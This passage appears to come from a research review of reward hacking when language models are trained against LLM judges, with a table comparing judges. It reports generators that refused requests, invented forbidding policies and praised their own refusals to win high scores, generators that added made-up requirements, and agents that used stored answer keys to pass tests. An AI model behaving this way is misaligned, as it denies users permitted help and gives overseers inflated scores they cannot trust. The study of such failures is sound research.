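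When judges scored immediately, every generator trained with them ended up exploiting them. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this and let the gold judge's scores peak higher, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented it.

By contrast, generators trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge too. The table compares four judges, where an agreement score of 100 is perfect.

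| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of generators late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's grading criteria | 89.7 | low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

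How often a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers didn't predict the result of training. The second and third judges agreed with it almost equally often, yet training with them led to opposite outcomes. The successful judges had each learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

But answers with high gold scores weren't always good. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama 3.1 8B generator trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The generator consistently refused the request, invented a policy that forbade it, and added text praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores. Even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target this pattern, the judge failed to detect it.

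The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, which suggests that the generator had found the strategy by then. Some of the earlier gains may have been genuine.

This result may also explain why imitating the gold judge's reasoning mattered so much. A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may acquire the same weaknesses, so a generator that exploits the small judge would also produce outputs that the gold judge wrongly accepts. A small judge with different weaknesses would lead the generator to outputs that the gold judge rejects. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

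The outputs also deceived a model that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama generator scored 89.6%, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its strategy was different and included adding made-up requirements to the user's request. Generators that started from Qwen models scored lower, so the effect isn't universal.

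### When the gold label is another model

A second model is therefore an imperfect gold label. It reveals only the errors it doesn't share with the judge, and training can lead the generator to errors that both models share, as also happened in Zhou's self-play experiments. Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Khalaf and colleagues all used a reward model as the gold standard in their main experiments with trained judges. If their judges and gold models shared weaknesses, exploitation was worse than their curves show. Gao and colleagues warned that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to real settings.

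Checkable answers avoid this problem, which is why the results of Yu, Lyu and Wang are easier to interpret. But the check has to be out of the generator's reach. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and passed every test, although they could solve only 68% without the keys. Wahi now includes some test cases that no agent could pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.
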